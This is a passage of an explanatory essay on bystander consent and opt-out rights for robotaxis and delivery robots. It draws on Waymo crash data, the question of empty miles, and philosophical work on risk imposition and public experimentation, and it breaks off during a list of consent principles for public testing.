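# Public Consent and Opt-Out Rights for Autonomous Vehicles and Robots in Shared Spaces

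## Who is exposed to autonomous machines in public, and what would it mean to ask them?

Autonomous machines now carry passengers and goods through ordinary streets in parts of the United States. A robotaxi is a car for hire that operates within a defined area without a human driver. A sidewalk delivery robot is a wheeled cart, usually slow, that carries food, medicine or other small cargo. Customers choose to use these machines, but the machines also pass large numbers of people who made no such choice. People disagree about whether those bystanders should have had a say.

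In a typical encounter in late 2026, a pedestrian waits at a crossing in San Diego. A car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, stops in front of her with a passenger in the back and nobody in the driver's seat. She crosses, and the car moves on.

Passengers ride by choice. Since 14 October, anyone in San Diego has been able to download Waymo's app and hail a ride, according to the company's blog post *From the road* (2026). Waymo's terms of service (2023) bar people who do not accept them from using the service, and require those who do to take certain disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Guests who ride with a customer also choose to get in, but their agreement to the terms is less clear. Advocate Magazine's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, written for trial lawyers, points out that these guests have no written contract with Waymo, although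 the company's terms purport to bind them too.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers, approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August, as Hubbard reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). In a written filing to the commission, Waymo argued that wide use of autonomous cars would improve access to transport and reduce injuries and deaths.

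The pedestrian accepted no terms and holds no permit. She also hasn't signed away a court hearing, so the missing contract is not purely a loss to her. She is a *bystander*, someone exposed to an autonomous machine without using it. The word also covers cyclists, other drivers and residents of the street. A passenger becomes a bystander on stepping out of the car, and the terms on the phone do not obviously settle what the company owes that person then. Hubbard's analysis of state data shows that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California between July and September 2026.

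Researchers who study robots use the term "incidentally co-present persons" for people who encounter robots without using them (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026, *Walking with Robots*). *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that they make up most of the people a sidewalk robot encounters.

The place matters as much as the person. A *shared space* is one that people cannot practically avoid and that nobody may use exclusively, such as a street or a sidewalk. (Traffic researchers use the term more narrowly, for areas where vehicles and pedestrians mix.) A customer who dislikes a restaurant's robot waiter can eat elsewhere, and a householder can send away a robot that comes up the garden path. A pedestrian at a crossing can do neither, because she has to get across town and, like Waymo, has no exclusive right to the road.

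### How many machines there are

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. In October 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from 400,000 in February. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities in service and 15 more on the company's list. Most of the rides are still in California, where Hubbard put September's total at about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier.

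Rides are a poor measure of exposure because people on the sidewalk notice passing cars whether or not they carry passengers, so it is better to count miles. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's California rides fell by 3% while its miles rose by 18%, to 33.3 million, and most of the extra miles were driven without passengers.

Tesla runs robotaxis with no supervisor inside in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, and keeps a safety driver in its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. The service is smaller than the number of areas suggests. In October, Tesla enlarged its Houston geofence, the digital boundary its cars are programmed not to cross, but had only 34 cars to cover the area, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026). Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo was then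 driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationwide. Tesla's fleet is still growing fast. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* put it at more than 1,300 vehicles in early December. Tesla did not make clear whether the 10 million miles in the title include miles driven with a human supervisor. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

There is less data on delivery robots. Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, has more than 2,000 robots across the United States, according to DoNews' *Serve Robotics与Grubhub合作启动三城机器人配送* (2026), a machine-written news brief in Chinese. Some places allow robots larger than the familiar cooler-sized ones. Han and colleagues note that Pennsylvania classifies delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them weigh up to 500 pounds empty and travel at up to 12 miles an hour.

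These figures all measure rides, miles or machines and leave out bystanders, who must outnumber riders many times over in a busy city. Most Americans have never ridden in a robotaxi.

### What would count as asking

Someone who says a pedestrian should have consented before a robotaxi came down her street could mean at least four different things by "consent." People who argue about robotaxis often switch between these meanings.

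*Informed consent* is a person's own voluntary agreement, given with an adequate understanding of what they are agreeing to. Waymo takes none of the steps needed to get it from a pedestrian at a crossing. The company would have to explain beforehand what the car is, how likely it is to hurt her, and what camera footage it keeps. She would also have to be free to refuse, and her refusal would have to change what the car does.

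*Tacit consent* is agreement inferred from conduct, such as seeing the car and crossing anyway, or continuing to use the road month after month. The inference holds only if people could have acted otherwise without undue hardship and knew how others would interpret what they did. Both conditions are doubtful on a street. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) records how people reacted when a vehicle came through pedestrian areas. In three of the encounters, pedestrians hesitantly started to cross ahead of it, then stopped to let it go first. One man was startled to find it behind him and hurried out of the way. Such reactions show that people want to avoid being hit, but they are little evidence of whether people agree to the vehicle being there.

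*Hypothetical consent* is the agreement that reasonable people would give if asked. Since nobody is asked, it can be used to test whether a practice is justified, but not to show that anyone authorised it. At the crossing, the test is whether a reasonable pedestrian who knew the crash figures and how the cars benefit other people would let them through. She might well do so, but the result applies to her only if reasonable people would broadly agree, and they may weigh a safer road against more filming quite differently.

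*Collective consent* is permission given for a group by a vote, a representative body or an authorised regulator. Of the four forms of consent, it is the only one plausibly present at the San Diego crossing, through the commission's approval in August. That approval would cover the pedestrian even if she had never heard of the commission or would have voted no. Collective consent does not require reaching each person on the street, though whether a state commission can speak for them is a separate question.

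Notice and consultation get mistaken for consent, but both are weaker. *Notice* means telling people about the machine, whether with a sign at the crossing or a spoken message like the one in the title of *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a field study of robots on the streets of Seoul. A pedestrian who gets notice can perhaps step aside, but she has no power over whether the machine comes. *Consultation* goes further, since somebody asks for her view before deciding. If she objects at a public hearing and the commission approves the cars anyway, it has consulted her without getting her consent.

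*Acceptance* is an attitude or behaviour, such as liking a machine, using it or putting up with it. People may accept a machine without having been asked for permission, or grudgingly give permission without accepting it. The usual ways of measuring acceptance also suit customers better than bystanders. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), a comparison of Germany and Japan, criticises research built on the technology acceptance model for this reason. The model is a standard account of why people take up a technology, and it assumes that they mean to use it. Companies similarly treat use by customers as acceptance by the public. In its October post, Waymo mentioned hundreds of thousands of riders in San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa and wrote that the cities "have embraced Waymo". The ridership is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show what the people at the crossings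 think.

Individual consent is difficult in a shared space because one person's refusal can become a *veto*, the power to stop something for everybody. A rider who refuses Waymo's terms can take the bus without affecting other riders. But if a pedestrian refuses and the car must therefore stay off her street, everyone who wanted a ride along it loses that ride. A right to consent thus gives each passer-by a veto over the street, unless the machine can leave that person alone while still serving others. The same condition applies to an *opt-out*, a person's power to end or avoid exposure by refusing where exposure is otherwise the default.

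### Three things a bystander might have to accept

The question imagined so far, whether the pedestrian consents to "the car", covers at least three separate things that happen to her at the crossing. She could reasonably agree to one and object to another.

One form of exposure is physical risk. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but the recent record is good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. DoNews' *Waymo自动驾驶出租车事故率较人类司机低95%* (2026), another machine-written brief, cites Waymo's own data showing 93% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

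The comparison assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven, which is doubtful because robotaxis drive many miles empty. If 47.9% of miles carry no rider, counting all crashes against only the miles with a rider raises the rate from 1.28 to roughly 2.5 per million miles, still well under 4.06. The two figures come from different periods and places, so the result is only indicative, but it suggests that a pedestrian is safer when a robotaxi replaces an ordinary car. She faces a small extra risk when it adds a trip that nobody would otherwise have made. On this count, hypothetical consent seems achievable, at least for Waymo, though its record is not evidence of other companies' safety.

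Recording raises a separate question of consent, which a low crash rate does not answer. Waymo tells riders in its privacy policy that it records video inside the car during trips, and audio only during calls with its support staff or when riders switch the microphones on. Riders therefore get an explanation and some choice about audio, while pedestrians have no account or settings to use. Pedestrians cannot sensibly ask a car not to detect them, because it has to detect them to avoid hitting them. Tesla's robotaxis rely on eight cameras to do this. But a person could accept being detected for a few seconds and still refuse to have the footage kept, searched or given to the police. A company could honour that refusal without taking any cars off the road, so the veto problem is much milder for recording than for physical risk.

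Autonomous machines also change how people negotiate the street. At an ordinary crossing, a driver and a pedestrian settle who goes first with a glance or a wave, but a driverless car offers neither. Brown and colleagues describe a "halting problem" that earlier research found in videos of self-driving cars. The car stops for no visible reason, other road users cannot tell whether it is giving way, and it may start to move just as they do. People near delivery robots do most of the adjusting, which Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) call "accommodation work" in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*. According to the summary in *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), bystanders stepped aside, changed pace or briefly gave up priority so that the robots could pass.

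Each of these adjustments is trivial, but they add up as the machines multiply, and they affect some people more than others. Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that robots would make them compete for space on the sidewalk. Their paper also describes a delivery robot that stopped on a curb cut, the short ramp between sidewalk and road, and blocked a wheelchair user from getting safely off the street. The company briefly withdrew the robot. Some people accused the woman of "whining" because no car had hit her, as if physical injury were the only thing she could object to.

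This third kind of exposure seems the least suited to individual consent. Everyone who uses a street shares its customs, and one pedestrian can hardly approve or forbid a change to them for everyone else, which suggests that the decision should be collective. Yet a majority of able-bodied residents might approve robots that mostly burden a few wheelchair users, who would then have reason to want protection that a vote cannot take away.

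### A claim to be asked

Hannah Pelikan, one of the researchers who followed the delivery robots, expects more conflict when robots appear in places where people have not chosen to have them, and she calls for a deeper public debate (Linköping University, 2024). Whether people would be right to object is a moral question, separate from her prediction, and it has two parts.

A pedestrian has a claim to be asked about autonomous cars if Waymo or the state would wrong her by going ahead without asking, even if no car ever touched her. Such a claim could be to decide alone or to decide with others. If she has a claim to decide alone, her refusal must count by itself, which leads to an opt-out or a veto. A claim to decide with others gives her a share in the decision, but she could lose the vote without being wronged. If she has neither claim, the company may still owe her a safe car, limits on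 the images it keeps of her, and compensation if it injures her.

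## Does exposing someone to a small risk require that person's consent?

The argument that a company needs a pedestrian's consent before it sends a driverless car down her street has four steps:

1. People have a claim against others that those others not harm them.
2. Exposing a person to a chance of harm infringes that claim, or a claim very like it.
3. Infringing a person's claim is wrong unless she has consented or there is a strong justification for going ahead anyway.
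4. A robotaxi exposes pedestrians to some chance of harm, and they have not consented.

If all four are true, Waymo wrongs the woman at the San Diego crossing unless it has a strong justification, even if its cars never touch her. Hardly anyone rejects the claim against harm, and every moving car poses some risk. The step from harm to a chance of harm is harder to defend. Philosophers call exposing another person to such a chance *risk imposition*, whether or not harm follows.

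### From harm to a chance of harm

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, uses a story about a log to examine whether imposing a risk on someone infringes a claim of theirs. D clears logs off his land and carelessly throws one onto the highway. C, who walks that way to work, sees it in time and does not trip. C has a claim that D not harm him, but D has not harmed him. D has therefore infringed a claim of C's only if what Thomson calls the Risk Thesis is true, namely that people have claims against others that they not impose risks of harm on them.

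Thomson rejects the quickest defense of the Risk Thesis, which counts a risk as a harm in itself. The argument is that most people would rather be bruised for certain than face a small chance of death, so putting someone at risk seems to make that person worse off. Suppose, though, that Thomson plays Russian roulette on Smith, the gun does not fire, and he never finds out. He might have preferred a bruise, but it is hard to say what harm she did him.

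The argument for consent can still hold, because it requires only that a risk can *wrong* someone. Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. Rowe observes that Beth wrongs Adam on a number of plausible accounts, and treats whether she harms him as a separate question.

Thomson's deeper doubt is about where such claims would stop. A man in Hong Kong could have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over D's log. If every risk infringes a claim, however small, then D infringed a claim of everyone who could possibly have reached that highway. Restricting the thesis to high risks works for Smith, because the number of bullets and chambers determines his chance of death. It works less well for C, who might have bruised himself, broken an arm or died. The probability of any one of those harms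 would not measure his overall risk, and the same problem arises for the pedestrian at the crossing.

Thomson concludes that playing roulette on Smith is wrong because it imposes a high risk on him without justification. She can explain why it is wrong without saying that Smith has a claim against it. In her theory, consenting to something removes one's claim against it. If a pedestrian has no claim against the small risk from a passing car, her consent has no claim to remove. Her agreement might still count in favour of the trip, but its absence would not make the trip wrong.

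That is hard to accept in Smith's case. Smith is the one who could demand an apology or knock the gun away, and his having a claim explains this better than a general rule about high risks does. It seems more plausible that only some risks infringe claims.

Thomson resorts to the law in her example of a log left in the road. Towns forbid dumping in the road partly because the danger would rise dramatically if everybody could do it. If the town had set aside a stretch of highway for debris, she writes, the person who left the log there would have done nothing wrong, even to someone who chose to walk there every day. A robotaxi with a state permit seems rather like a log on that stretch. But Thomson hopes that people would rarely use the road in her example, and Waymo's cars run on streets that everybody needs.

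### If every risk needed consent

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how improbable a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates rights. He considered counting an action as a violation if the probability of the harm multiplied by its size reaches some fixed value. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so it sets no minimum for harms that are certain. Nozick could not see how it could set a principled threshold for harms that are only possible.

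Robotaxis pose a very small risk to pedestrians. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians in 271.3 million driverless miles, or one in about 39 million miles. At that rate, a car driving a tenth of a mile past a pedestrian would injure someone on foot about once in 390 million passes. If exposing a pedestrian to any risk without her consent infringes her rights, each of those passes wrongs her.

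Every pass by a bus, a van or a neighbour's car exposes a pedestrian to a small risk, as a robotaxi does. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a person's right not to be killed cannot extend to every act that slightly raises her chance of dying, because it would then forbid others to drive in the town where she lives. If drivers needed everybody's actual agreement, any resident could block any other, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". This *paralysis objection* is a serious problem for people who would require only robotaxi companies to get consent, since pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either.

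Defenders of a right against risk can say that risks below some threshold don't infringe it, or they can accept that risks infringe it and require compensation each time. Sune Holm examines both strategies in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) and finds significant practical problems with each. Holm thinks that without an adequate account of the threshold, the paralysis problem seems to make the right untenable.

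A risk threshold applied to each act separately also ignores the acts' combined risk. Nozick noted that many acts may together be frightening even if each is too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause fear by itself. If a different person performs each act, nobody is responsible for the total risk. Banning every act would be excessive, so somebody has to decide which are valuable enough to permit. Running trains, he observed, can endanger passers-by as much as forced Russian roulette with enough chambers, but trains are valuable enough to allow.

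Robotaxis differ from private cars because a single company decides how many miles the whole fleet drives. A private motorist drives a few thousand miles a year. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in a single quarter, which at the rate above would produce roughly one crash injuring a pedestrian, and it could have chosen to drive fewer. The paralysis objection still defeats a demand for consent each time a car passes someone, but it does much less to justify the size of an operator's fleet.

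### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson keeps a weaker form of the right. Each person has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, which holds unless something outweighs it. He calls the problem of deciding when it is outweighed the exemption problem. Part of his answer is reciprocity. A may expose B to risk by driving because B may do the same to A. The risks exchanged need not be of the same kind, since modern life involves many kinds. On this view, others may expose a person to a risk if it belongs to a system in which people share risks fairly and from which she herself benefits. Hansson adds that such a system may have to compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

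The legal philosopher Charles Fried had earlier suggested that people would agree to a common pool in which each may impose "normal" risks of death on the rest. Nozick replied that some people bear these risks without benefiting from the pool. A child killed by a car has had no comparable benefit from imposing risks on others, and it doesn't help her that the adults around her faced the same risks when they were young.

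Robotaxis do not meet the simple sense of reciprocity, because a pedestrian does not run a fleet and cannot physically endanger Waymo in return. But a pedestrian who never drives gets little reciprocity from human motorists either. In Hansson's wider sense, she could benefit from robotaxis without riding in one, if they replace drivers who are more likely to hit her. The wheelchair user from the previous section is a harder case, because she gains little from a delivery robot and finds it parked on the curb cut. A system that leaves her worse off does not meet Hansson's condition, even if it works well on average.

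Hypothetical consent is another possible test, but Hansson doubts that its best-known versions help. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing a society's rules without knowing what position they would hold in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise average well-being. In the case of robotaxis, Harsanyi's choosers would presumably look at total injuries, and Rawls's at whoever ends up worst off. Hansson sees no benefit in having people who face real risks pretend not to know what they already know about themselves.

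T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People know their own positions, and each person's objection counts separately. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains, adding up expected benefits can always justify a loss to one person by a large enough gain to somebody else. Scanlon's test avoids this familiar fault because the person who loses can object on her own behalf.

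Contractualists disagree about whether to weigh people's objections to a risk before or after anyone knows who will be hurt. In *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), James Lenman asks how people could reasonably accept the risk of a harm that they would refuse if someone inflicted it directly. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), considers each person's prospects beforehand. He imagines choosing between two vaccines for children who will otherwise die of a virus. One is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other protects a child completely 999 times in a thousand, but when it fails, the child dies. Frick defends the riskier vaccine because it gives every child the better prospect. Contractualists who judge by outcomes can answer that a dead child has a far graver complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

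Whether objections are assessed before or after an injury matters less for robotaxis than for vaccines. If the cars lower every pedestrian's chance of injury, nobody has a strong objection beforehand. Afterwards, a person hit by a robotaxi has a grave complaint, but so would the unidentifiable person whom a human driver would have hit instead. Either way, whether consent is required depends on whether the cars reduce the danger, and for whom.

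Whether the risk is justified also depends on what the company knew when it started. John Oberdiek, whose book on risk is reviewed in Jotwell, judges risk by the evidence available at the time and requires people to take reasonable care in investigating before they act. He rejects Thomson's reliance on facts that emerge later. Thomson holds that a man who flips his light switch and, by a freak chain of events, sends a bolt of electricity through his neighbour's house has acted wrongly even though he could not have known. By Oberdiek's standard, Waymo's record to 2026 supports what it does now, but cannot show that the company was justified in opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

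### Paying instead of asking

Nozick would let some people cross others' boundaries without consent if they pay compensation and if consent is impossible or very costly to obtain. This is the case when nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, as with pedestrians. He listed three possible rules for a risky act: forbid it, permit it if those actually harmed receive compensation, or permit it if everyone at risk receives compensation.

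He thought paying everyone at risk would be fairest but enormously cumbersome. Using the robotaxi figures, if an injury were worth $1 million, one pass down the block would create a debt of about a quarter of a cent, which the company would have to divide among all the people on the sidewalk. Paying only the injured is far easier, though no payment can compensate a person who has died.

Compensation also does not remove fear. Someone who hears that a stranger broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the stranger lucky. But if you tell that person you may break their arm next month and will pay them $2,000 if you do, they will spend the month afraid. Nozick concluded that a society may prohibit acts that people dread even when they expect full payment, partly because those who escape the injury get nothing for their fear. He was less sure how fundamental this reason is. People who grow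 up with frequent, random dangers may come to treat them as normal, and traffic seems to be an example. If alarm at driverless cars fades in the same way, fear will be a weak basis for requiring consent.

### Does using the road count as agreeing?

A company could avoid most of these problems by showing that pedestrians have already agreed. John Locke made a similar argument about government in his *Second Treatise* (1689). He wrote that anyone who enjoys any part of a state's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway".

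David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country shows consent only if a person is free to leave. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no such freedom. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by remaining there, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

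Locke and Hume were arguing about political obedience, but Hume's point applies to roads with little change. To avoid every street that Waymo uses, a San Diego resident may have to give up her job, and she was there before the cars. Crossing in front of one shows only that she prefers crossing to staying at home, not that she consents to the risk.

Tacit consent is somewhat more plausible for other drivers, who chose to get a licence, impose risks themselves, and can hardly object to traffic as such. But they agreed at most to share the road with other licensed people, and many could not easily stop driving. Nozick remarked that losing permission to drive seriously disadvantages a person in a society that depends on cars. Tacit consent does not explain why children may be exposed to the risk, since they hold no licence and choose few of their own journeys.

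### Do robotaxis lower the risk?

The best reply to the demand for consent is that robotaxis make bystanders safer. If they do, steps one to three of the argument could be true and the cars still permissible, because there would be no added risk to consent to. Thomas Byrne defends the general idea, which he calls offsetting, that someone who increases the risk of a death may cancel the imposition by reducing that risk by an equal amount. A robotaxi creates a new way for a pedestrian to get hurt, but it removes another if it takes a human driver off the road.

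Waymo's safety data to June 2026 cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. They had about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The 82% covers all injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt, including passengers and people in other vehicles. The reduction was 93% for pedestrians (7 crashes against an expected 93), 86% for cyclists (9 against 65) and 82% for motorcyclists.

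The company made these calculations itself, but they use crash reports that federal rules require, and the method has passed peer review. The human benchmark is adjusted for unreported injury crashes and for the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. An empty car has no occupant to injure, which slightly lowers the robotaxi's injury rate. However, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, so empty seats cannot explain much of the difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes over an earlier 50 million miles. The 68% reduction in reportable crashes of all kinds comes from the same study.

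The data have gaps that matter to bystanders, and they leave out freeways. Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare deaths reliably, so it groups them with serious injuries, a category that shows a 95% reduction. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its cars with taxis. The insurance institute could not calculate other companies' crash rates because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

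A low crash rate per mile reduces injuries only if robotaxis replace enough human driving. Robotaxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77, so the total number of injury crashes falls only if robotaxis drive less than about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replace.

Waymo gives a different threshold, saying that its service would cause a net increase in crashes only if total miles driven rose by more than 80%, which it calls unrealistic. This reasoning is mistaken because the net effect depends on the ratio of robotaxi miles to the miles they displace. In a city with a billion miles of driving, if robotaxis drove 10 million miles and displaced only 1 million, total driving would rise by 0.9%, but injury crashes would still go up by about three.

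Driving without passengers raises that ratio. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed 86 million miles that Waymo reported to California's regulator and found a passenger aboard for about 54% of them. The share was 36% in August 2023, when the commercial service began, and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. It had fallen to 52.1% by the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard's figures. Human ride-hailing drivers also drive without passengers for more than 40% of their miles, according to one estimate that Abdelhalim cites.

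The table uses the 52.1% share and Waymo's overall crash rates to compare several assumptions about how riders would otherwise have travelled. Each calculation assumes that passengers travel the same distance either way, and that a bus runs whether or not one more person boards it, so a rider who switches from the bus doesn't reduce other driving.

| What the passenger miles replace | Robotaxi miles per human-driven mile displaced | Change in injury crashes |
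|---|---:|---:|
| Human ride-hailing, 40% empty | 1.2 | −80% |
| Private car trips | 1.9 | −66% |
| Half private car trips, half public transport | 3.8 | −32% |
| One quarter private car trips, three quarters public transport | 7.7 | +36% |

The percentages compare crashes involving robotaxis with the human-driver crashes they displace, not with all crashes in a city. Total injury crashes would not rise if about 34% or more of Waymo's passenger miles replaced private car trips. The rest could replace public transport or walking, or be trips that nobody would otherwise have made.

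The transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) that empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" of robotaxi companies. They do weaken those claims, because Waymo's (2026) estimate that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes assumes that every robotaxi mile replaced a human-driven one. If only miles with a passenger did, and California's share of such miles held in all five areas, the number would be about 350. Empty miles alone would therefore still leave a large safety benefit.

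Trips that replace public transport could do more damage, but there is little evidence about them. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, told a conference that the company wants to replace the use of personal cars and will not pull people from transit. He also said that Waymo makes the ride-hailing sector grow, which suggests that some of its trips are new. Asking current riders how they would otherwise have travelled would provide better evidence than a promise about future riders.

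The margin varies by place and by type of victim. In San Francisco, human drivers have ten times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, but in Los Angeles they have only 2.9 times as many. If half of Waymo's passenger miles in Los Angeles came from public transport, and its cars there ran empty as often as the state average, injury crashes in the city would rise by about a third. The margin is widest for pedestrians. Even in the table's worst case, crashes that injure them would fall by roughly 40%, while crashes that injure cyclists would rise slightly. The pedestrian estimate is based on only seven crashes, so a few more would change it noticeably.

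On present evidence, Waymo probably lowers the risk to the pedestrian at the crossing. That gives the company a strong justification of the kind the third step allows, and makes it hard to insist that she must individually consent to the physical risk.

### Who bears the remaining risk, and who gains

A lower total number of injury crashes can still leave some people worse off. Rear-end crashes are the clearest example. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169, a much smaller improvement than at intersections, where they were in 15 against an expected 404. If robotaxis replace private car trips and run empty as often as they do in California, the human-driven miles they replace would also have produced about 88 of these rear-end crashes, so the benefit would disappear. If some riders would otherwise have taken the bus, these crashes would increase. Most drivers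 are probably still safer overall because injury crashes at intersections fall so much.

The mix of crashes also changes. Rear-end collisions make up about half of the injury crashes that Waymo lists by type, compared with a sixth of those in the human benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crash types across every company that reports to the federal regulator. Its method does not require mileage data, so it can include competitors that disclose less than Waymo, but bystanders cannot use it to learn whether those competitors' vehicles are safer than human drivers.

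Autonomous cars that share software and support staff can also fail at the same time, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Hansson gives the example of three safety valves in a factory, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If they stand in the same hall, the chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire can destroy them together. California's regulator questioned Waymo about cars that stopped in the road during a power outage. The company first claimed that its data on the stoppages were confidential, then chose to disclose them.

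A record of 271 million miles shows the failures that have happened so far, averaged over many versions of the software. It is weaker evidence about a rare fault that could affect a whole fleet. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A pedestrian who accepts the crash figures and still feels uneasy is not necessarily irrational.

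She may also object to the terms of the exchange. Nozick saw a problem with letting people cross others' boundaries so long as they pay full compensation: the victim ends up no worse off, but the other person keeps the entire gain. In a real negotiation, the victim could have held out for a share. Waymo earns fares on streets where bystanders bear the remaining risk, and the company chose the safety benefit they get in return. "The only winners are rich people," one critic says in The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026). That is too strong if the cars prevent hundreds of injuries, but a bystander can be safer and still think the gains are unfairly divided.

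Some objections, like those to filming and job losses, have nothing to do with crashes. The same article reports that more than 800,000 Californians work for ride-hailing services, not counting taxi drivers, and cites an estimate of $24,000 to retrain each displaced worker. Even a city that accepted all of Waymo's safety figures would still have to decide who pays for the retraining.

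## Is running autonomous vehicles on public roads an experiment on the public?

Researchers must normally get people's informed consent before testing a new drug on them, even if the researchers expect it to help. Some critics of road testing argue that companies should also have to get consent from pedestrians. If these critics are right, Waymo's good safety record is not enough to justify testing without that consent.

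### Guinea pigs and review boards

Hospitals and universities that study people have *institutional review boards*, committees that must approve a study before it begins. In *Self-driving cars*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Handel and Johnson (2015) wanted the law to require similar boards for companies developing autonomous cars, with members from the public, government and ethics as well as the company. They were mainly worried about choices that engineers program in advance, such as whether a boxed-in car should swerve onto an apparently clear sidewalk to avoid a child. They wanted somebody to represent the public in these choices, but did not propose asking each pedestrian.

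In 2017 Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, suggested that road tests were "human-subject research" and that an ethics board should perhaps clear them first, as Newcomb reports in *Are Autonomous Vehicle Tests a Public Hazard?* He reasoned that most gadgets directly affect only their users, while a test car affects everyone around it. He compared test cars to Waze, a navigation app that was sending streams of cars through quiet neighbourhoods. His argument might therefore also apply to navigation apps, though few people would expect an ethics board to approve a change to one. At a conference, Lin spoke more bluntly of "Human Guinea pigs" and likened the rollout to rushing a drug to market, according to Stanford CIS's *Future Safety of Autonomous Vehicles Highlighted at Conference*.

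Some developers also liked the medical model. In a World Economic Forum article (2018), an engineer who builds autonomous shuttles proposed testing self-driving cars the way companies test new medicines. The article appeared in February, the month before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona.

After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Aarian Marshall's Wired essay *The Lose-Lose Ethics of Testing Self-Driving Cars in Public* described the dilemma her death exposed. Testing on public roads endangers people who never volunteered, but keeping the cars off those roads could delay a technology that might save many lives. James Lentz, who ran Toyota's North American business, acknowledged that "a hundred or 500 or a thousand people could lose their lives" in crashes like the one that killed Herzberg (quoted in Silverman, 2018). Toyota announced a pause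 in its own public testing within days of her death.

### Millar and Heppner's argument

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) develop the complaint that the public are being used as guinea pigs into a full argument. They call a technology "safety-critical" if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, whatever its designers intended. Vaccines meet this definition, and they argue that automated driving and social media algorithms do too.

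Millar and Heppner then argue that companies routinely test such systems on people who don't know they are part of a test. Examples include Uber's cars in Arizona and Tesla's automated driving features, which Tesla for years labelled "beta", the software industry's term for a product that still needs testing by real users. They cite a count of 736 crashes and 17 deaths involving Tesla's systems since 2019. That count shows that the risk was real, but without the number of miles driven, it cannot show whether the software made driving more dangerous.

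Millar and Heppner compare this testing with medical research. Even at the worst of the Covid pandemic, they write, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterwards. They see no good reason to protect people from one kind of risky test and not the other. They conclude that companies testing safety-critical machines in public should adopt at least three principles from medical research: obtaining informed consent, keeping existing safety equipment working, and reporting harm. Only the first depends on anyone's agreement. They do not ask for randomised trials or claim that robots and drugs are alike in every respect.

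Their consent principle would require a company, at a minimum, to:

- tell people that they are subjects of a technological experiment;
- describe its nature and purpose;
- explain the foreseeable risks;
- give them a meaningful chance to opt out.

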